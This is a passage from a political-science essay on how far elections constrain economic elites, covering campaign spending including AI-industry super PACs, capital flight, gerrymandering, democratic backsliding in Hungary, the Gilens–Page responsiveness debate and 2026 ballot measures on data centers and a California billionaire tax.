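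Elites can also control economic policy for decades without ending elections, if ending them takes more power than influencing policy. Acemoglu and Robinson call this captured democracy. In their model, elites get their way more often than under a dictatorship, because the money they spend trying to end elections also buys influence over policy. They acknowledge that this result depends on their mathematical assumptions.

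In the American South, planters kept low-wage plantations after freed slaves got the vote, but later took the vote away from them. Chile is a better example of elites controlling elections without abolishing them. Until 1958, Chile's parties printed their own ballot papers, so a landlord could hand one to his workers and see that they used it. A worker who refused could lose his job and his home on the estate. Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson found in *Land and Power* (2008) that right-wing parties did much better in places with many such workers, and that this difference disappeared after Chile introduced a single official ballot.

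In the 2008 model, elites want power so that they can hold down wages. Under full automation there would be no wages to hold down, but elites would still gain from low taxes, so the same reasoning would apply.

### Campaign money

Elites are spending more on actual power, and the clearest sign is the rising share of American campaign donations from the richest 0.01% of households. By Boix's figures, that share had reached 40% by 2012. Court rulings in 2010 allowed super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. In the 2024 elections, Elon Musk alone gave more than $250 million, nearly 2% of the roughly $15 billion spent on federal races.

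Donations can buy access to politicians even if they don't decide an election. In an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. It told some offices that the attendees were donors and others only that they were constituents. Members of Congress and their senior staff were three to four times as likely to meet with attendees described as donors. The experiment measured only access, and a meeting doesn't always change how a member votes.

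AI companies and their investors spent heavily through super PACs in the 2026 midterms. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the AI and cryptocurrency industries' committees spent $250 million between them. They won safe races, but most of their money in competitive races backed losers. After the AI committees lost their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, the rival network Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First supports regulation and has received money from Anthropic, so it was not a neutral judge. Its existence also shows that the industry's rich donors don't all want the same laws.

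Money may be more effective in primaries, where fewer people vote. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published in The Intercept, tracked the committees' spending. Public First and its larger rival, Leading the Future, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to the summary of the figures in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Of that, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a bill to regulate AI and who lost. By late October, only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and Leading the Future still had $34 million.

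It is hard to say how much influence this money bought. Some of the $21.3 million supported Bores, who might have lost anyway. The Republicans the industry backed in November were running in a strong year for Democrats. The committees may also influence lawmakers they never spend against, because anyone who watched the Bores race could see that writing an AI bill might bring a similar campaign against its author. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

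Voters also may not know who is paying. Leading the Future, which got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors, routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

### The threat to invest elsewhere

Owners can influence a government without donating anything. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that governments depend on businesses to invest. If a new tax makes investing less profitable, firms hire fewer people, and voters blame the government. Politicians can foresee this, so they may never propose the tax. The owners don't have to conspire or intend to punish anyone.

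In France, François Mitterrand's Socialist government nationalized banks and large companies in the early 1980s, raised benefits and introduced a wealth tax. Money left the country and the franc fell. Under pressure from this, as well as from inflation and a trade deficit, Mitterrand turned to austerity in 1983, though he kept the wealth tax. Investors sometimes oppose policies that benefit the rich, too. In September 2022 they sold British government bonds after Prime Minister Liz Truss announced large tax cuts without saying how she would pay for them. Ten days later she dropped her plan to abolish the top rate of income tax.

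Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein showed in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988) that a government can, in principle, tax owners heavily without reducing investment if it taxes only the profits they take out of their companies. Suppose the tax is 40% and a company has made $100. Its owner can take the money out now and keep $60, or leave it in the company to earn 10%, then take out $110 next year and keep $66. Waiting earns the owner 10%, just as it would without the tax.

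But owners also react to taxes they expect. If there is no tax this year but the opposition promises a 40% tax next year, the owner can take out $100 now or keep $66 by waiting, and will take the money now. An economy can therefore suffer when a party that wants to tax the rich looks likely to win, even if its tax would do little harm once in place. Przeworski and Wallerstein also assumed that owners could not move their money abroad.

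Automation would reduce what a country loses when a company leaves. If a company that pays $60 million a year in wages and $10 million in taxes moves abroad, the country could lose $70 million a year. If machines had already replaced all the workers, the country would lose only the $10 million in taxes. Voters would then have less reason to fear a company's departure, and Lindblom's mechanism would weaken.

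However, the company could also leave more easily, because it would no longer need the country's trained workers. If most people lived on payments funded by taxes on machines, losing those taxes would hurt them as much as losing their wages does now. The outcome would depend on how many companies supplied the revenue and what tied them to the country, such as power plants, data centers or customers.

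Taxing companies where their customers live makes it harder for the companies to avoid the tax by moving. Canada tried this with a 3% tax on the revenue that large technology companies earned from Canadian users. In June 2025, it dropped the tax two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. The companies were unlikely to abandon their Canadian customers, but they had the support of the US government, which could hurt Canada's exports.

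### District lines and ballot initiatives

Through gerrymandering, a party that controls the drawing of district lines can win most of the seats with less than half the votes. Suppose 200 of a state's 500 voters support the ruling party, and it divides the state into five districts of 100. By putting 51 of its supporters in each of three districts and the other 47 in the remaining two, it can win three of the five seats with 40% of the vote. The Supreme Court's *Callais* ruling made it harder to challenge gerrymanders that weaken minority voters.

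In Wisconsin in 2018, Democratic candidates for the state assembly won about 53% of the vote but only 36 of 99 seats. Some of the gap arose because Democrats are concentrated in cities and because Republicans did not run in some districts. After the state's supreme court threw out the old districts, Democrats won 45 seats in 2024.

Gerrymandering can also backfire. In the example, the ruling party wins each of its three seats by 51 votes to 49, so it would lose all three if two of its voters in each district switched sides. A party can protect itself with larger margins, but then it wins fewer seats.

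About half of American states let citizens put laws or constitutional amendments to a popular vote, which gives them a way around a gerrymandered legislature. Legislators have responded by making initiatives harder to pass. In August 2023, Ohio's Republican legislature asked voters to raise the threshold for constitutional amendments from a simple majority to 60%, three months before a vote on abortion rights. Voters refused, and the abortion amendment passed with about 57%. A similar amendment in Florida got 57% in 2024 and failed, because Florida already required 60%.

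Legislators can also undo the result of a vote. In November 2024, about 58% of Missouri's voters approved a higher minimum wage and paid sick leave. The legislature repealed the sick leave the next year, after business groups lobbied against it. It did so even though Missouri's workers could still strike and employers still needed them.

### Who owns the news

Media owners can influence which scandals voters hear about and which candidates they see. *The Fox News Effect* (2007), by Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, compares American towns where cable companies had added the conservative channel Fox News by 2000 with similar towns where they had not. It estimates that Fox raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, which could decide a close election but would not keep an unpopular government in power.

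Readers have limited power over newspaper owners. In October 2024, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos stopped The Washington Post, which he owns, from endorsing Kamala Harris for president. More than 200,000 people canceled their subscriptions within days. But the decision stood, and an owner as rich as Bezos can afford to lose subscribers.

### Decisions out of voters' reach

In *Ruling the Void* (2013), the Irish political scientist Peter Mair argued that European parties had lost touch with the public. They had fewer members and depended more on state funding, and politicians had handed many decisions to regulators, central banks and the European Union. Voters could still replace a government, but the new one had much less power over policy.

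In July 2015, about 61% of Greek voters rejected the terms of an international bailout. Their government accepted similar or harsher terms about a week later. Greece's banks had closed and depended on the European Central Bank, which voters can't remove. But Greek voters also wanted to keep the euro, and the governments on the other side also had voters who didn't want to lend more.

Delegation doesn't always help elites. A parliament that lets an independent commission run elections gives up some of its own power in order to protect voters. Whether delegation helps elites depends on who appoints the officials, whose interests they serve and whether a later majority can take the power back. The UK Parliament can change the Bank of England's mandate with an ordinary law, while changing the European Central Bank's mandate requires the agreement of every EU country.

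### Elected leaders who weaken elections

The political scientist Nancy Bermeo observed in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) that open coups and blatant vote fraud had become rarer since the Cold War. More often, elected leaders weaken the institutions that could stop them. They may appoint loyal judges, send tax inspectors to hostile newspapers and change the election rules, usually by legal means. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way call the result competitive authoritarianism if opposition parties can still win elections but the government uses the state to hold them back.

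V-Dem tries to measure such changes. More than 4,200 scholars and other experts answer questions about each country, such as how often officials harass journalists, and V-Dem combines the answers into scores from 0 to 1. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic.

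They report that democracy for the average person is back to its 1978 level. This average gives the most weight to the countries with the most people, such as India. If every country counts equally, democracy is back only to its 1995 level, about 10% below its 2012 peak.

V-Dem's score for the United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and V-Dem no longer classes the country as a liberal democracy. The steepest drop was in how well Congress restrained the president. V-Dem's experts reassess elections only in election years, so the 2025 score still reflects the 2024 election, which they judged free and fair. The fall is therefore evidence that other checks had weakened, but not that voters had lost the power to remove their government.

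In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at facts that require less judgment than expert ratings, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic, perhaps because of news coverage. V-Dem researchers replied that such facts miss subtler attacks on democracy, and that they had found no sign of their experts becoming harsher.

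Both sides could be partly right. A government that silences critics and packs the courts because it is unpopular might still lose as often as before. Little and Meng's measure bears more directly on whether voters can remove their rulers, but V-Dem's scores may give earlier warning that voters will soon lose that ability.

Voters have reversed several declines in democracy. Nord and colleagues link recoveries to elections in Brazil in 2022, Guatemala and Poland in 2023, and Botswana and Mauritius in 2024. Mauritius had just stopped counting as a democracy when its voters replaced the government. But Poland's democracy score is still below its 2015 level, partly because the old government's changes have been hard to undo. Zambia's voters removed an autocratic government in 2021, but the new government then began restricting rights too.

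### Hungary votes out Orbán

Hungary was a harder test because its ruling party, Fidesz, had spent sixteen years strengthening its hold on power. Viktor Orbán became prime minister in 2010 with a two-thirds majority, which let his party write a new constitution and election law without the opposition. In 2014 Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats with 45% of the vote. In 2018, pro-government business owners gave more than 400 media outlets to a single foundation.

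Hungary's election of April 12, 2026 was competitive but unfair, according to the *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) by ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The authorities had redrawn more than a third of the constituencies in 2024 without an independent body, and recent amendments had removed campaign spending limits. Public broadcasters favored the government, and state bodies and state-owned companies repeated the ruling party's messages. A coalition of Hungarian civil groups also found "systemic inequalities", according to Daily News Hungary's *"Systemic inequalities" marked Hungary's 2026 election*.

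ODIHR also received credible reports that people had used public work schemes and social services to pressure Roma and other vulnerable voters. Like the workers on Chilean estates, these voters got their income from someone who might care how they voted. If most people lived on state payments, a ruling party could try to pressure nearly everyone this way.

Orbán lost anyway. Tisza, a new party led by Péter Magyar, won about 53% of the party-list vote to Fidesz's 39%, with turnout at about 79%. Observers rated the voting positively in 99% of the polling stations they visited. Before the vote, people had worried that Orbán might not accept defeat, but he congratulated Magyar early on election night (Michigan Public, 2026). He called the result "painful for us, but clear" (RFE/RL, *Hungarian Opposition Leader Magyar Scores Landslide Win To Oust Orban*).

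The election rules had favored Fidesz mainly because they gave the largest party a far larger share of seats than of votes. In 2026 the largest party was Tisza, which won 141 of 199 seats, or 71%. Several smaller opposition parties had stood aside to avoid splitting the vote. The win gave Tisza the two-thirds majority it needed to change the constitution. A narrower win could have left it in office but unable to undo much of what Fidesz had done, as happened in Poland.

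This is strong evidence that voters can remove an entrenched government without a general strike, despite unfair districts and a hostile press, as long as officials count the votes honestly and the losers leave office. But Hungary's employers still needed workers, and the country belonged to the European Union, which had suspended some of Hungary's funding over concerns about the rule of law. Levitsky and Way found that governments of this kind were more likely to give way to democracy where they had close ties to the West. An equally unpopular ruler with oil money, loyal troops and no such ties might not have conceded.

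### What AI would make cheaper

AI makes propaganda much cheaper to produce. ODIHR saw AI-generated videos during the Hungarian campaign, some of them meant to frighten voters about an opposition victory. The opposition won despite the videos, and elites who use AI this way still need people to watch and believe their propaganda.

Surveillance may be a greater danger. Boix points out that dictators often can't tell sincere supporters from people who are only afraid. Better information would let them arrest a few organizers before a protest instead of attacking a crowd, which takes less effort and provokes less anger. They could also learn which complaints to settle. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny said in 2010 that his government used the internet as "some kind of a focus group". An elected leader could use the same methods to weaken an opposition party without banning it.

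Erosion by elected leaders might also become easier if software replaced some of the prosecutors, tax inspectors and editors whose cooperation they now need.

AI makes less difference to gerrymandering, because mapmakers have used ordinary software for decades and a party still has to control whoever approves the maps. The same is true of moving a decision to a central bank or an international body, which still takes a law or a treaty. AI could give its owners much more money for campaigns, but the 2026 midterms suggest that spending more doesn't reliably defeat candidates in competitive races.

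Citizens could use AI as well. A system that read every bill and helped people organize against the ones that would hurt them would make it easier to take part in politics. Boix expects AI mostly to help whoever already holds power, but he also expects countries with working constitutions and strong civil societies to pass laws against its abuse.

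## How far elections constrain the rich today

Hungarian voters removed a government that had spent years tilting elections in its favor. But a new government may also listen mainly to the rich. Political scientists test for this by measuring responsiveness, or how far policy changes when the preferences of a group of citizens change. They use polls that asked people whether they favored a particular policy change, such as a higher minimum wage, to estimate support for it among people with low, middle and high incomes. Then they check whether the government made the change within a few years. If governments are no more likely to make a change when middle-income people favor it than when they oppose it, these people probably have little influence.

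### Gilens and Page's result

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page applied this method to 1,779 proposed changes in US federal policy that national polls had asked about between 1981 and 2002. They compared people in the middle of the income distribution with people at the 90th percentile, who had household incomes of about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. People at the 90th percentile are affluent but not rich enough to count as elites, so Gilens and Page used them as a stand-in for the very rich, whom ordinary polls rarely reach. In a 2011 survey, the views of the top 2% of earners were much closer to those of the top 10% than to the average person's.

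Gilens and Page also recorded which powerful interest groups favored or opposed each change, and whether the change happened within four years. Their model is roughly

chance of change = a + b₁ × middle's support + b₂ × affluent people's support + b₃ × balance of interest groups

Each b shows how strongly the chance of change is related to one group's wishes when the other two groups' wishes stay the same.

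| | Estimate on its own | Estimate with the other two included |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income people | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent people | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Support from middle-income people seemed to matter a lot when considered on its own. Once the model also included affluent people and interest groups, the estimated effect of middle-income support fell to 0.03, with a standard error of 0.08, so the true value could easily be zero. A policy change had an 18% chance of happening if one in five affluent people favored it, and a 45% chance if four in five did. The chance was about 30% whether one in five or four in five middle-income people favored the change.

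Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" on policy. Middle-income people may still often get the policies they want, since affluent people often want the same ones. But if Gilens and Page are right, middle-income people get those policies only because the affluent or interest groups happen to agree with them.

The model explains only about 7% of the variation in which policy changes happened, so much depended on other things, including the many ways to block a law in the American system. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. Business groups had nearly twice as much effect as groups with mass memberships, mainly because more of them took part in each fight. Labor unions and AARP were among the few groups that tended to want what average citizens wanted, so as unions declined, voters may have lost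 an ally in Washington as well as the power to strike.

This result is a problem for both sides of the dispute about labor leverage. Between 1981 and 2002, American employers depended heavily on middle-income workers, and those workers could vote. If they still had almost no influence, votes were already a weak constraint on the rich, even when employers needed the voters' labor.

### Two groups that usually agree

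It is hard to measure the separate influence of two groups that usually agree. Suppose a parliament considers 100 proposals. Most middle-income and most affluent people favor the same 45 and oppose another 45, and parliament does what they want. They disagree about the last ten. A parliament that listened only to the affluent would still give the middle what it wanted 90 times. All the evidence about who has influence therefore comes from the ten disagreements. If the affluent win six of them, changing a single decision would leave the two groups even.

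A statistical model can also use how strongly each group favors a proposal, which gives it more information than ten yes-or-no contests. But the differences between the groups are often small, and polls measure them with error. In the American data, support among the middle and support among the affluent have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together. Gilens and Page thought that errors common to both measurements had inflated this figure, and their correction reduced it to 0.78.

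Omar Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, tried Gilens and Page's method on artificial data in which the middle had more than half as much influence as the affluent. In over 20% of his trials, the method still estimated the middle's influence at essentially zero. Gilens replied in 2016 that Bashir had kept only about 5% of his artificial datasets, and that the middle looked unusually weak in those. When Gilens removed this filter and undid another step, fewer than 1% of trials gave a false near-zero result. This answers the simulation well, but Bashir also had a simpler objection based on counting who won.

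### How often the middle wins

Most middle-income people disagreed with most affluent people on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. Bashir found that the middle got its way on 47% of these. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the rich win*, likewise found that the affluent won 53% of the time. This is strong evidence against the popular version of Gilens and Page's result, in which the rich almost always win.

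But win rates can hide a large difference in influence, because only about a third of the 1,779 proposed changes happened. Opponents of a change therefore usually won, and Bashir notes that the middle was more often opposed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the affluent and the middle disagreed on 100 proposed changes, of which the affluent wanted 70 and the middle wanted 30. Each group wins when a change it wants is made or a change it opposes is not. If governments ignored everyone and made a third of the changes at random, the middle would win about 57 times. Now suppose governments made 28 of the 70 changes that only the affluent wanted, and 5 of the 30 that only the middle wanted. The middle would win 47 times, which looks nearly even, but the affluent would get 40% of the changes they wanted and the middle only 17%. Although the real split may be less lopsided, a 47% win rate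 is compatible with a considerable advantage for the affluent.

Peter Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that policy ends up about where it would if governments represented the middle and ignored the affluent. The two groups may differ in how much they like a policy, but both usually like the same policies most. Gilens objected that it isn't enough for people to get what they want by coincidence. Enns replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* that two groups can be equally well represented even if one likes a policy more. If 80% of the affluent and 65% of the middle favor a law, passing it satisfies most people in both groups.

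Middle-income voters may get the policies they want because they influence the government, or only because the affluent want the same policies. At present, an affluent lawyer and a bus driver both live mainly on what they earn, so they have some of the same reasons to want a healthy job market. If automation left the affluent living on income from owning machines and everyone else on state payments, the two groups would probably agree less often. If middle-income voters had been relying on that agreement, they would then get fewer of the policies they want, even if elections worked exactly as before.

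### Did the method create the gap?

In his earlier work, Gilens dealt with the overlap in opinions by studying only proposals on which two groups' support differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this produced a statistical illusion called Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two sets of data disappears or reverses when someone combines them. An invented example with four proposals shows how it works:

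| Who likes the proposal more | Poor people's support | Affluent people's support | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent people | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Affluent people | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Poor people | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Poor people | 70% | 50% | 30% |

In the top two rows, a proposal with 20 points more support from poor people has a ten-point higher chance of passing. The same is true in the bottom two rows. But if we combine all four rows, the chance falls from 40% to an average of 35% and then to 30% as poor people's support rises, so their support seems to make a proposal less likely to pass. As affluent people's support rises, the chance increases from 20% to 35% to 50%, which makes them look more influential than they do in either pair of rows.

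Enns found this pattern in Gilens's data. On the 723 proposals where support among poor and affluent people differed by more than ten points, Gilens had estimated responsiveness at 0.02 to the poor and 0.46 to the affluent. After Enns accounted for the fact that proposals were more likely to pass when affluent people liked them more than poor people did, his estimates were 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

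Enns doesn't conclude that the two groups have equal influence. When he made artificial data in which governments listened only to the affluent, a similar correction still produced an estimate of 0.31 for the poor. He thinks the groups' opinions are too alike for these data to show whose opinions affect policy. He also finds that the 2014 model's results depend heavily on how much of the overlap in opinion comes from polling errors, which nobody knows. The public as a whole and organized interest groups differ more in what they want, so the data do allow a comparison between them, and both seem to affect policy to a similar extent.

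The correction leaves one difference between the groups in place. Among proposals with equal support from affluent people, those with less support from poor people are more likely to pass. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether this was much different from what people already believed about the power of the rich. Enns replied that it might not be an advantage for the affluent. In 1986, 17% of affluent people and 6% of poor people supported cutting $700 million from Medicare, the federal health program for older Americans, so a better chance of passing the cut was bad for most people in both groups. Enns suggests that billionaires, large companies or politicians themselves may have wanted changes that nearly everyone else opposed.

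Gelman's question is still a good one for judging how well elections constrain the rich. A system that favors policies with more appeal to richer people is tilted toward them, even if their opinions don't cause the tilt. But Enns is also right that these data can't measure the power of billionaires, because two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could together earn enough to count as affluent in this research.

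Actual votes avoid some of the problems with polls. Enns cites work by Eric Brunner, Stephen Ross and Ebonya Washington, who compared how California's legislators voted on 77 issues with how people in the state's richest and poorest neighborhoods voted on the same proposals. They did not find that people with lower incomes got less representation.

Averages over many years may also hide the effects of elections. Agustin Markarian, Jacob Hacker and colleagues studied racial and other groups in *Race, Responsiveness, and Representation in US Lawmaking*. According to Matt Grossmann's interview with Markarian, *Which groups win policy under each party?*, different groups get the policies they want under Democrats and Republicans. A group that wins under one party and loses under the other could look powerless on average, even though its success depends heavily on who wins elections.

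### Countries with stronger unions and less campaign money

If campaign money and weak unions explain why American policy favors the affluent, northern European policy should favor them less. *Government of the People, by the Elite, for the Rich* (2018), by Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer, tested this in Germany, where parties get much of their money from the state. Using roughly 850 poll questions from 1980 to 2012, it found that political decisions were clearly related to what the rich wanted, but had no relationship, or a negative one, to what the poor wanted.

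Ruben Mathisen found in *Affluence and Influence in a Social Democracy* (2023), which covers about 600 issues over five decades, that Norwegian policy followed the preferences of the affluent more closely than those of poorer citizens. This happened even though Norway has low inequality and strong unions, which should make it harder for the affluent to dominate.

The online appendix to the book *Unequal Democracies* (2023) gives comparable estimates for four countries. The table shows how many percentage points the chance of a policy change rises when a group's support for it rises by ten points.

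| | Germany | Netherlands | Norway | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor people (10th percentile) | −1.5 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| Middle-income people | 0.1 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Affluent people (90th percentile) | 3.5 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 2.1 |

Policy responds more to the affluent than to the poor in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. The gap in Norway and Sweden, where at least half of employees belong to unions, is at most about half the gap in Germany and the Netherlands, where only about one in six now do. But Swedish policy seems to respond very little to poor or middle-income people, even though Sweden has the strongest unions of the four. With so few countries, this is at best weak evidence that unions make policy respond more equally to rich and poor.

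Income groups mostly agree in Europe too, which causes the same problem for the estimates as it does in the American data. When the appendix's models include two groups at once, the estimate is positive for the richer group and negative for the poorer one. Middle-income support therefore seems to make a policy more likely when the model also includes the poor, but less likely when it includes the affluent. It is hard to believe that governments reject policies because the middle wants them. More likely, policies do better when they appeal more to richer people than to poorer ones, for reasons that these models can't identify. Enns criticizes several of the European researchers' methods on much the same grounds as he criticizes Gilens.

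*The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, by Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell, compares a broader set of countries and finds that policies match what the rich want slightly more often than what people with lower incomes want. Like the American win rates, this measures how often each group gets what it wants, not whether it caused the outcome.

Given these studies, campaign money alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Poorer people vote less in many countries, and few members of parliament have ever had a low-paid job, so politicians may misjudge what poorer people want or not share their views. The gap also appears in countries where unions can still shut down much of the economy, so labor leverage doesn't prevent it.

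### What happens when more poor people's votes count

A better way to test the power of votes is to find a case where more of poor people's votes were suddenly counted, for reasons unrelated to their other sources of power. This happened in Brazil in 1998. Brazilians had voted for state legislators by writing a name or number on a paper ballot, and many who could barely read left it blank or made a mistake that invalidated it. New electronic machines let them type a candidate's number and check it against a photograph.

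At first only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters got the machines. In *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (2015), the economist Thomas Fujiwara compared places just above and just below this cutoff. He found that the machines raised valid votes by more than 10% of turnout, mostly by helping people with little education.

The machines changed elections sooner in states where a greater share of voters lived in the larger municipalities. Fujiwara used this difference in timing to estimate the machines' effect on state budgets, and found that they raised health spending by about a third over eight years. Public health care mattered most to poorer Brazilians, because richer ones often paid for private care. Mothers with little education made more prenatal visits and had fewer underweight babies, while more educated mothers saw no such improvement.

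The voting machines allowed more poor Brazilians' votes to count but didn't make it easier for them to strike or riot, so the result is unusually clean evidence that votes themselves can change public spending. It is consistent with the spending that followed women's suffrage and the Voting Rights Act in the United States. But Fujiwara found a change in what states spent money on, which is easier to achieve than a new tax on the rich. Poor Brazilians also gained a larger share of the vote in a democracy that was already working, and the study doesn't show whether elites would have tolerated this if they hadn't needed anyone's labor.

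*Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* (2015), by Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu and colleagues, followed countries from 1960 to 2010 and estimated that becoming a democracy raised tax revenue as a share of GDP by about 16% in the long run. A country that had collected 20% of GDP would collect about 23%. But the paper found no reliable effect on inequality.

They offer several possible explanations. Elites may capture the new democracy, or the middle class may vote for benefits that go mainly to itself. Democracy may also open up jobs and markets from which some people gain much more than others. Countries choose when to become democratic, so this evidence is weaker than Fujiwara's. The result is still disappointing for anyone who expects voters to take a lot from the rich, as was Scheve and Stasavage's finding that wars, but not universal male suffrage, raised top tax rates.

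### Votes on data centers

Voters sometimes decide directly on questions that matter to wealthy companies. According to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on November 3, 2026, about data centers, which house the computers that run AI systems. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reports that voters favored limits in 40 of them.

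Voters approved five complete bans on data centers and twelve partial ones, some of which cover only large centers. In Maine, they approved three six-month pauses. In Wilmington, Ohio, they refused four times to rezone residential land for industry. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring a review of certain developments. Nine of the 40 votes had no legal force.

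Voters had also favored limits in all six local votes held earlier in the year. Ohio alone had 21 of the November measures, and an October poll found that 71% of people there wanted a temporary ban on new data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

Labor leverage had little to do with these results. A data center needs few workers once it is running, so local people could not do it much harm by refusing to work there. But they could withhold permission to build, which gave them power over companies far richer than their towns, as long as courts and officials enforced the results.

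However, a company that loses a local vote can try somewhere else. If it needs one site and thirty towns have suitable land, twenty-nine of them can refuse without stopping it. Bans would limit the industry only if they covered most of the good sites or if states adopted them. State legislatures can also often override local rules, and companies may find it easier to win over a legislature than a town of angry residents.

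The votes are also a limited test of whether people can constrain the rich, because they kept an unwanted building out of town without taking any of its owners' money. Many residents were also worried about water, noise and pressure on the electricity grid, and might have opposed a factory for the same reasons.

### California's billionaire tax

Californians voted the same day on Proposition 40, which would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of Californians worth more than $1 billion, mostly to pay for health care. A health care workers' union, SEIU-UHW, had put it on the ballot and expected it to raise $100 billion. Voters rejected it by 52.8% to 47.2% (Hwang 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*).

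Opponents of California's proposed billionaire tax outspent supporters by more than ten to one. A committee fighting the tax raised more than $333 million, including large donations from Google co-founder Sergey Brin and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Billionaires had a strong reason to spend this much, because reducing the chance of a $100 billion tax by just one percentage point would save them an expected $1 billion, more than twice the $378 million that Hwang reports. Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which elites buy influence to make up for lost legal power, predicts this kind of spending.

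The money probably decided the result. The tax would have passed if about 3% of voters had switched sides, and a campaign this large might well have persuaded that many. But politicians whom voters trusted also objected to the tax, including Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, and so did the state's largest teachers' union. Opponents warned that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their future income taxes. Lindblom thought this threat would restrain governments, and in this case it may have led voters to reject the tax.

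Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets. Billionaires gave $159 million to the campaign for it, according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026). Unions of firefighters and police officers promoted it as a way to protect pensions and retirement savings. The legislature can't repeal the ban, so supporters of a wealth tax will first have to win another popular vote. Like the constitution that Chile's generals wrote, the ban protects the rich from later majorities, but California's billionaires won it through a popular vote.

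The same voters permanently extended a tax increase on individual incomes above about $371,000, which helps pay for schools. Voters in Washington State kept a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado voters approved higher rates for people with higher incomes. ABC News notes that campaigns spent far less on the Washington and Colorado measures than on the billionaire tax.

So American voters can still raise taxes on the rich, at least when the tax is on income and the rich don't spend hundreds of millions of dollars to stop it. The union that proposed the wealth tax intends to try again in 2028 if the legislature doesn't find another way to fund health care. A second attempt would have to overcome Proposition 42 as well as billionaires' spending against it.
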